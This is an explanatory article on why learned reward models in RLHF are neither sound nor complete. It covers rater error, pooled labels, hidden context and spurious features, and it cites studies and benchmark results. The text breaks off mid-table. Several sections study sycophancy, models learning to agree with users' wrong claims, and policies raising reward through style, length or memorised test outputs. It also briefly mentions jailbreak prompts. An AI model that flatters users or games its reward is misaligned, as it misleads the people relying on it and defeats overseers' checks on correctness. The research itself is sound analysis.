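# Limits of learned reward models in RLHF and their effect on fine-tuned language models

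## How a reward model works and what it would mean for it to be sound

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. First, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, then learns from those choices to give any pair of prompt and answer a single score. Finally, the language model, called the policy in this setting, learns to produce answers that score highly.

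*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) worked out the method on Atari games and simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and its pipeline became the standard one.

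A reward model's score predicts what people would prefer. For much of what people ask a chatbot, that is close to what they want. But a synthesis route, a program, a proof, a drug dose or a point of law is also right or wrong regardless of who likes it, and the score reflects correctness only through what the people comparing responses knew and noticed.

### Why learn a reward at all

Reinforcement learning needs a number to increase, such as the score in a game, but most tasks don't come with one. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write that goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a simple formula that roughly captures the goal will often maximise the formula in ways that leave its owner dissatisfied. However, people can recognise good behaviour even when they can't define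 or demonstrate it. For example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

Text has the same difficulty. Researchers in translation and summarisation had long trained models against formulas that count the words an output shares with a human-written one. Ziegler and colleagues used human comparisons for tasks where such formulas are poor proxies for quality. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of humour, where a user may want a funny answer but no one has a written criterion for funny. Asking people to write ideal answers for the model to imitate is slow and expensive, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that comparing two candidates is often much easier than composing a perfect one.

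Customer demand also supported the case for a learned reward. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, about 57% were for open-ended generation and brainstorming, while about 18% were for classification and question answering, which an automatic metric can grade. Their labelers also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with a learned reward, to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. The case for a learned reward was therefore good for tasks that had no specification, but it is weaker for tasks that have one, and the same reward model usually scores both.

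### From comparisons to a score

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which is more accurate, longer and more cautious than the first. The record contains the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the rater's reason.

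For InstructGPT, about forty contractors first wrote model answers, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Later training starts from this fine-tuned model, called the reference model, and should not move too far from it. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons from one reading of the prompt. To build the reward model, the team took a language model, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and made the network output a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y.

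What links that number to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about paired comparisons. It holds that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until the choices that people really made come out as probable as possible. For each pair, with W the answer that the rater preferred and L the other, the loss is

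loss = −log σ(r(x, W) − r(x, L))

and training lowers its average over all pairs. A few values show how it behaves.

| Score gap, A minus B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The training loss is high when the network scores the rejected response far above the preferred one, so the network learns to keep the gap between scores narrow where raters disagree. The formula also implies that raters almost never make mistakes when the gap is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed instead that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

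The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves every prediction unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A score of 3 therefore means that an answer is preferable to one that scores 2, not that it is correct. If both answers in a pair are wrong, one of them still wins the comparison, and training still raises its score.

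### From the score to a trained model

In the last step the policy trains to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and the average E runs over prompts x and over answers y that the policy itself writes. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, again over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and it is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. The weight β sets the price of departing from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gave some answer 1% of the time and the policy now gives it 10% of the time. The logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the answer forfeits 0.23 points of score. On the Bradley–Terry scale a gap of 0.23 corresponds to a preference of about 56%, which is not much of a toll.

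Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the answers varied, to keep the text coherent and on topic when the raters look only at style, and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. But the penalty measures distance from the reference model, so it penalizes correct and wrong answers equally if the reference model is equally unlikely to give them.

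The objective has an exact mathematical solution, but training can only approximate it by sampling. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, makes answers more probable if they score above the estimate of a separate network, the value model, and less probable if they score below it. It clips each update so that the policy changes only a little at a time. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics, drops the value model, which is typically as large as the policy, and instead compares each answer with a baseline calculated from the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Both algorithms work with any numerical reward, whether it comes from a reward model or from a compiler.

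### Soundness and completeness

Soundness and completeness are terms from logic, and they presuppose two things that RLHF does not supply. One is a specification, an explicit statement of what counts as a correct answer to a task: that a program returns the sorted version of every list, say. The other is a checker, a program or tool, such as a compiler or a proof checker, that accepts or rejects an answer against the specification. Write S(x, y) for "answer y meets the specification for task x". Then:

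- A checker is sound if, for every x and y, whenever it accepts y, S(x, y) holds.
- A checker is complete if, for every x and y, whenever S(x, y) holds, it accepts y.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Both properties also depend on the specification. Suppose a test suite compares a program's output on ten lists with their sorted versions. The suite is sound and complete as a checker for "gives the right output on these ten lists". As a checker for "sorts every list", it is still complete but no longer sound, because a program that only stores the ten outputs would pass.

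A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts or, if the checker only gives scores, a wrong answer that scores highly. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. A sound checker has a false-positive rate of zero on every set of answers. A rate of zero on a thousand test answers does not prove that a checker is sound, because it could still accept a wrong answer outside that set.

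When a task is hard for the model, many of the answers a checker accepts can be wrong even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are correct, and a checker has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. It accepts 90 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted answers are wrong. If 500 of the answers had been correct, the same checker would have accepted 450 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, and about 5% of the accepted answers would have been wrong.

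### Why a learned score has neither property

To ask whether a reward model is sound, we first have to turn it into a checker by choosing a threshold t and accepting any answer that scores at least t. The comparisons used to train the model don't determine t, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged.

Suppose a rater who is not a chemist compares two answers to a question about the product of a reaction. Answer A names the wrong product and gives a tidy mechanism. Answer B names the right product with no explanation. The rater picks A, as most people would if they could check neither answer. A reward model that correctly predicts this choice must score A above B. If the threshold t is no higher than A's score, the model accepts a wrong answer and is unsound. If t is higher than A's score, it is also higher than B's, so the model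 rejects a correct answer and is incomplete. No threshold makes the model both sound and complete, precisely because it predicts the rater's choice correctly. An extreme threshold could still give one of these properties trivially, since a model that rejects every answer is sound. A useful threshold would have to be just above the score of the best-scoring wrong answer, but finding that answer requires a sound checker, which is what we lack.

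High accuracy at predicting preferences therefore doesn't show that a reward model is sound. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of unfamiliar labelers 69.6% of the time. The reward models predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler did, which is probably close to the best one could expect. But all three figures measure agreement with labelers' choices, and they would be the same if the labelers had all made the same mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues similarly noted that success with their raters showed that the reward model and policy fit those raters, but left open whether the ratings captured what anyone cares about.

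So far this section has treated the reward model as a perfect predictor, which real ones are not. Chaudhari and colleagues distinguish the learned score from what they call the oracular reward, the function that would exactly reproduce people's preferences for every prompt and answer. Many different functions fit the same finite set of comparisons, and almost all of them differ from the oracular reward on other prompts or answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text), there are more than 10^450 possible answers of 100 tokens, while a dataset of 33,000 prompts with at most nine answers each contains fewer than 300,000 answers. Nearly all of the possible answers are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the labelled ones. A developer can verify that the learned score rose during training but can only infer whether the oracular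 reward rose too. The oracular reward would itself be unsound wherever people prefer wrong answers, as the chemist's example shows.

A learned score can still help with accuracy. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Labelers often notice inventions, so a score that tracks their choices will on average be higher for accurate answers. But soundness has to hold for every accepted answer, and the score does not identify which answers are in the remaining 21%.

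### Unsound, unreadable, sparse

The abstract of *RLSF* (Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024) lists "unsound black-box reward models" among the limitations of RLHF, along with the difficulty of collecting preference data and the reliance on sparse scalar rewards. These are three separate complaints, and they call for different remedies.

A reward model is unsound if it can score a wrong answer highly, and it is a black box if users can read the score but not the grounds for it. A system can have one of these faults without the other. A rule that awards a point for every hundred words is easy to understand but unsound as a test of correctness. A commercial theorem prover that returned only "accept" and kept its workings secret could be sound, although its users would have to take that on trust. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human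 Feedback* that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. Publishing the weights removes the secrecy, but no one can simply read off from several billion numbers why one answer scored higher than another.

The reward is sparse because the reward model gives one number for a whole answer, after the last word. If one line of a forty-line program is bad, the low score applies to all forty, and training needs many more samples to isolate the faulty line. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this sparsity to the raters, who judge complete answers because partial sentences are hard to judge. A sound checker can be just as sparse if it returns only a yes or no on a long proof. A learned model that scored every line would be dense but could be wrong about every line. For someone who needs correct answers, unsoundness is a more serious problem than sparsity, which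 mainly slows training, or opacity, which makes errors harder to find.

Jha and colleagues don't formally define "sound" in their main text, but they use the word as logicians do. They contrast learned rewards with symbolic tools such as solvers, provers, algebra systems and compilers, which check answers by explicit rules and can return a certificate, such as a proof or an error message, that locates the fault. They propose training on that feedback instead. In the introduction they write only that a learned reward is "approximate (possibly unsound)", which is the more careful wording, since a learned network could in principle happen never to err. They also describe RLHF as collecting correct and incorrect cases by hand, which overstates what the usual data record, namely which answer a person preferred. Their own standard for generated code is a test suite. No algorithm can decide for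 every program whether it does everything a description asks, so they count a program as correct if it passes all its tests, a verdict that is also unsound when measured against the fuller specification.

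## How errors enter when preferences are collected and fitted

A developer who collects preferences has to decide who compares the answers, what those people may look up, whether they may decline to choose, and how to combine their labels. Each decision can lead to labels that rank a wrong answer above a correct one, even before training begins. Fitting the reward model also leaves some questions unresolved, no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

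### Who compares, and what they can check

Much public preference data comes from people with no expertise in the subject. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers pick the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users vote between answers from two models. These raters can tell immediately whether an answer is fluent, but checking whether it is true takes work.

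In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 answers, and a different group rated the same answers for overall quality. The first group agreed closely on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less closely on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). The paper estimates that refusals lowered the overall rating most and that factual errors lowered it much less, so people who rate overall quality give correctness less weight than someone who needs an exact answer would want.

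Tone also affected how accurate the crowdworkers thought an answer was. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and checked 300 of the answers for errors themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for authoritative answers. They also thought that cautious answers had more factual errors than answers in a normal tone, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers concede that their own marks were not strictly unbiased. Still, because they varied the tone deliberately, this is better evidence than the correlation of 0.68 they found between assertiveness and rated quality. Good answers may simply sound more assertive, which would also produce a correlation.

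In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters prefer accurate corrections to persuasive agreement. For each of 266 misconceptions, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, without the internet or any fact-checking tool. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The test was severe because the team had generated 4,096 agreeable answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. However, the raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, whereas a user voting on an answer to their own question might.

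### When agreement with the user wins

Sycophancy is agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues tested whether ordinary preference data favor it. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and then predicted the human choices from those features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability.

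This analysis did not separate agreeing with a user who is right, which is not a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did, using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On two test sets, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human verdicts about 92% of the time. For each dataset, the paper then calculated the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

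| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Community Alignment, the newest of the three datasets, samples annotators across five countries. When a user's moral claim was invalid, its raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, while Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred the more agreeable one. Whether human feedback teaches models to flatter therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, and a model may still learn that agreement itself earns reward.

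Users of deployed systems seem to resemble the Arena voters. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments from 2025 in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the models that gave them again. A developer that trains on its own customers' votes should expect those votes to favour sycophancy to some degree.

### How far raters agree

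Two labelers who choose between two answers at random agree half the time, so a raw percentage makes agreement look better than it is. Kappa, a common correction, sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. If chance agreement is 50%, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers is a kappa of about 0.45. For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters.

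Using experts as raters does not always increase agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.087 among experts who rated answers about mental health on the factor "boundaries", so differences between the answers accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Averaging their scores, the usual remedy, gives a number that may match no expert's judgement.

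Other studies found better agreement. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had people rate emotional support on three qualities, labeled Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Experts reached kappas of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40, while laypeople had ICCs of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. The two statistics are closely related, so the gap is probably real, although the expert sample was small and the interval around the 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64. For *Med-RewardBench* (2025), three general practitioners trained on a written guideline and then chose the better answer to medical questions on each of six dimensions, including accuracy. All three agreed on most dimensions. This is more informative than the finding that at least two agreed on every choice, which is guaranteed when three raters have only two options.

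Lay raters can also miss differences that experts notice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated several chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians rated some models clearly better than others on accuracy and potential harm, whereas the laypeople rated all of them about equally well. For ChatGPT, laypeople found the answers that physicians thought more accurate harder to understand. Fifteen raters is a small sample. All four of these studies also concern health, and chemists or programmers may agree more often because more of their questions have a single answer.

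Agreement between raters is better evidence that a label is correct when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each rater picks the better answer 84% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters then agree on 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of pairs, about the level among InstructGPT's labelers, and a majority of five is right 97% of the time. Now suppose an authoritative tone misleads lay raters, so that each picks the correct answer only 40% of the time. A majority of five is then right 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15%. Adding raters therefore makes the majority more accurate only if each rater is right more often than not.

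### Guesses, ties and abstentions

A rater who cannot tell which answer is better must still choose one, unless the developer lets raters abstain. Suppose one rater in ten knows that answer A is correct and the other nine choose at random. A wins 55% of the comparisons, and the fitted score gap is 0.20. If the nine could abstain and the developer dropped their labels, A would win every remaining comparison.

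Chatbot Arena lets voters declare a tie, and Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, counts ties in 31% of 57,477 votes. A tie can mean that two answers are equally good or that the voter could not see the difference, so a developer would do better to offer "equal" and "cannot tell" as separate options. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) takes a partly similar approach, with a rubric that covers abstention and question difficulty as well as correctness. But abstention removes only the raters who realize they cannot tell, so those persuaded by a confident tone will still vote.

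Some labels do not reflect any view the annotator holds. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite sixty years of research in which people answered survey questions on which they had no opinion. When they removed the least consistent annotators from ratings of harmfulness, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The figure may well be lower for factual questions, which depend less on judgement.

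Noise of this kind is visible in trained reward models. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found that in 26% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a reward model trained on that dataset still gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to label the pairs, it agreed with the human on 86% of those where the reward model had agreed with the human both before and after that training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed both times. This shared disagreement between separately trained models suggests that many of the labels they both reject are mistaken or ambiguous, although the models may share a bias.

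### What pooling does to the experts

Most pipelines combine all raters' labels and fit a single score to each response. Suppose that, for one kind of question, 80% of the labels come from lay raters, who choose the correct answer 40% of the time, and 20% come from experts, who choose it 95% of the time. The pooled preference for the correct answer is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between the correct and incorrect answers is then log(0.51 / 0.49), or about 0.04. The experts' labels alone would have given a gap of about 2.94.

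| Share of labels from experts | Pooled preference for the correct answer | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 10% | 45.5% | −0.18 |
| 20% | 51% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 |

When experts supply less than about 18% of the labels, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. At 20%, the correct answer wins 51% of comparisons, and its lead in score is so small that a bias toward longer answers worth a tenth of a point would outweigh it. Collecting more labels from the same mix of raters only makes the estimate of that 51% more precise, and it takes about 10,000 labels to distinguish it from an even split by two standard errors.

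The reward model loses the experts' near-certainty because its inputs do not include who gave each label. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and the instructions the rater followed.

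A comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no algorithm can always recover the ranking of answers by average value, even with unlimited comparisons. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant causes one unit of annoyance to each of the 80% who don't need it and is worth 100 units to each of the other 20%. Mentioning it then gains an average of 19.2 units per user. If it were worth only one unit to the 20%, mentioning it would lose an average of 0.6. The votes are 80 to 20 against in both cases, so no method that uses only the votes can tell them apart.

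They also prove that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, a Bradley–Terry fit instead ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. With only two answers, the majority's choice ranks first. With three or more, an answer can score below one that it beats head to head. In an example from Xing, A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst. At one setting of the example's numbers, the majority prefers the better answer in every pair: 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. But A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%, so the fitted model scores B above A. This could happen if B and C use the same method, which makes C's mistake obvious beside B, while A uses an unfamiliar method that raters find hard to judge.

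Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a ranking fitted to pooled preferences still matches the ranking by average value if hidden context only adds noise that is the same for every answer. The lay raters' errors described above don't meet this condition, because they favour one answer over the other.

HH-RLHF contains hidden context, since raters judged one half of it for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness half and 25.1% for one trained on both.

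When raters have followed different instructions, one remedy is to fit a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half of the data and 77% on the harmlessness half, but only 53% on the combined data. The lower figure revealed the mixture without any record of which instructions the raters had followed. A wide distribution shows that raters disagree about an answer, but it doesn't show which of them are right.

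That distinction also qualifies the claim in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) that a pooled reward cannot distinguish unanimous cases from evenly split ones. For a single pair it can, because a unanimous vote produces a wide score gap. But two camps with opposite convictions and a crowd that doesn't care both produce a gap near zero, so the reward cannot distinguish between them. Gârbacea concludes that models should learn each user's preferences separately. That is reasonable for tone or level of detail, but a drug dose should not depend on the user's preferences.

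### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine only the differences between their scores, so each prompt's scores have their own unknown zero point. This does little harm during reinforcement learning, because adding a constant to the score of every answer shifts the objective without changing the best policy. It causes problems when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by pooling answers to different prompts and keeping the highest-scoring tenth for further training. A wrong answer to one question may then outscore a correct answer to another. Liu and colleagues advise either fixing the zero by convention or reading the scores only as rankings. Judging one answer to a prompt as right or wrong would give that prompt's scale a fixed point.

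The cause of a preference can be just as hard to recover. Suppose that in every pair the correct answer is also the longer one, and that the data imply a score gap of 2. The reward model might give 2 points for correctness and none for length, 1 point for each, or 2 points for length alone. All three fit the data equally well. But if the wrong answer is the longer one, they predict that raters will choose the correct answer 88%, 50% and 12% of the time, respectively. Collecting more pairs of the original kind would not help to choose between them.

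*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) deliberately trained reward models on data that a shortcut could fit. The task was to find the odd one out among five foods. In one training set, the other four were always fruits, so the rule "pick whatever is not a fruit" worked as well as the intended one. Reward models trained on a single category in this way often did no better than random guessing (one in five) on other categories.

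*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also found that, on simulated robot tasks, standard reward models improved only slightly as the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 2,000, because the extra data reinforced their reliance on spurious features. A method that used both the comparisons and the raters' stated reasons kept improving.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) explains that a rater's expertise alone can create a spurious cause of preference, because it may affect both which answers they see and which they choose. Experts, for instance, tend to ask technical questions and so receive technical answers, which they may also like better than other people do. A reward model trained without information about who was asking may learn that everyone prefers technical language.

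Comparisons also do not show why a preference is weak. Xing describes the log-odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that a rater would see after full deliberation, β measures the rater's attention to that difference, and η is a default such as a liking for a familiar format. An even split may mean that Δ is small because the answers are about equally good, or that β is small because the difference is hard to see. The second case is the dangerous one for exact tasks, since a single wrong sign in a long derivation is easy to miss but makes the result wrong. The labels depend only on the sum, so neither a larger network nor more data can separate its parts. Even when β is known, low attention increases the number of labels needed to establish which answer is better. If the signal is already weak, halving β roughly quadruples the minimum number.

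Other signals from the rater, such as response time, could help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices revealed almost nothing about how much closer it was, but their response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. It is not known whether the same holds for people who read long technical answers, though annotation platforms typically record response times already.

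Finally, a reward model has to extrapolate when it scores answers unlike any that raters have seen. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, propose a way to find some of these cases. For several answers to a prompt, they measure how many standard deviations each answer's reward lies above or below the average, do the same for the probability that the original model gives it, and send the answers with the largest mismatch to human raters. But a mistake common in both models' training data would produce no mismatch, so this method would miss it.

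### What more labels, experts and tools can repair

| Source of error | Would more labels of the same kind cure it? | What else would, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Yes | Several labels per pair, each at full price |
| Mistakes that lay raters share | No | Experts, or search and testing tools for lay raters; both make each label slower and dearer |
| Experts outvoted in the pool | No | A record of who gave each label, which costs little |
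| Unknown zero for each prompt | No | A right-or-wrong mark on one answer per prompt, from someone able to judge |
| Spurious cause of preference | No | Pairs in which the two causes come apart, or written reasons from raters |
| Answers unlike the data | No | Labels on those answers, and again whenever the policy moves on |

Hiring experts can reduce factual mistakes, but their labels cost more, so a developer can buy far fewer of them. If an expert label costs ten times as much as a lay one, the budget for 30,000 lay comparisons buys 3,000 expert ones, which leaves larger gaps in coverage. Several lay labels may be a better purchase than one expert label on questions that lay raters usually get right, but no number of them can replace an expert label on questions they usually get wrong. Having both groups label a small sample would help the developer tell these questions apart.

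*Thomson* (2026) describes experts as expensive and low-throughput, and recommends screening the written guideline for gaps before any expert sees it, so that they don't spend paid hours discovering that they read the instructions differently. This helps if the disagreement comes from the instructions, but it may not help with the mental-health ratings, where the experts seem to have applied different frameworks.

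Tools for raters cost less than experts for checking anything a lay person can verify, such as a date, a quotation or the output of a program. It is less clear how much tools improve the labels. Sharma and colleagues showed that unaided raters become less reliable on hard misconceptions, but they didn't run the same test with a search engine available. Neither tools nor expertise will remove a spurious feature. If the correct answers in the data are nearly always the longer ones, even a perfect rater will prefer the longer answer nearly every time, and the reward model cannot separate the effect of correctness from that of length.

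## Testing a reward model before training against it

Scoring a few thousand answers takes far less compute than training a policy, so a developer can look for many of these faults before reinforcement learning begins. Choosing which answers to score is the hard part, because a reward model can do well on a test that resembles its training data and still score a confidently worded wrong answer above a cautiously worded correct one.

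### Accuracy on held-out answers

The simplest test is to hold out some comparisons when fitting the reward model, then count how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. This measures only agreement with the raters, so some public benchmarks use answers whose quality someone has checked. The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), consists of prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected answer.

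*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it scores the right answer highest, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the results of the top scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with eight billion parameters.

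| Domain | Prompts | How the benchmark decides which answers are right | Top scorer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models must agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks the constraint | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics and human annotation | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4% |
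| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2% |

The overall score, 84.1%, is the plain average of the six. It overstates performance on exact tasks, because the two highest results are for judging when to refuse and whether an answer stays on topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, averaged only 79.5% but scored 89.8% in mathematics. A developer who needs a scorer for mathematics would therefore choose badly by picking the model with the highest average. The mathematics scores are also imprecise, with a margin of error of about six points either way, because they are based on 183 prompts.

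The mathematics result also depends on using only three wrong answers per prompt. With fifteen wrong answers of the same kind, the top scorer's success rate could be as low as 28% (0.776 to the fifth power) if each had an independent chance of outscoring the correct one. The rate would stay near 78% only if the reward model failed on the same prompts regardless of the number of wrong answers.

The ties domain covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. Exact tasks often have this structure too. For example, many different programs can sort a list. If the scores of correct programs differ by more than the gap between correct and wrong programs, a policy can raise its score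 more by changing its style than by fixing a bug.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that, in mathematics, the starting model mattered far more than the preference data. Reward models built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is strong at mathematics, beat those built on Llama models ten times the size.

### Changing one property at a time

Accuracy on held-out answers shows how often a reward model is wrong but not why. A more informative test takes a correct answer, changes one property that doesn't affect correctness, and checks whether the reward model still scores it above the same wrong answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three belong to the Skywork series and share a training recipe but start from different language models. Malik and colleagues at the Allen Institute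 for AI released the fourth. The fifth is a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project that uses an older network called DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, the researchers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct attempt (171 words on average) and one incorrect attempt (184 words) per problem. The same model then expanded each correct attempt, to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer was short or long.

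To test hedging, they compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on four datasets covering school mathematics, academic exams, general knowledge and reasoning. They reasoned that a direct correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

The sycophancy test added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. It counted only questions on which the reward model had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion, so not knowing the answer could not explain why the model agreed with a wrong suggestion.

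| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
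| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

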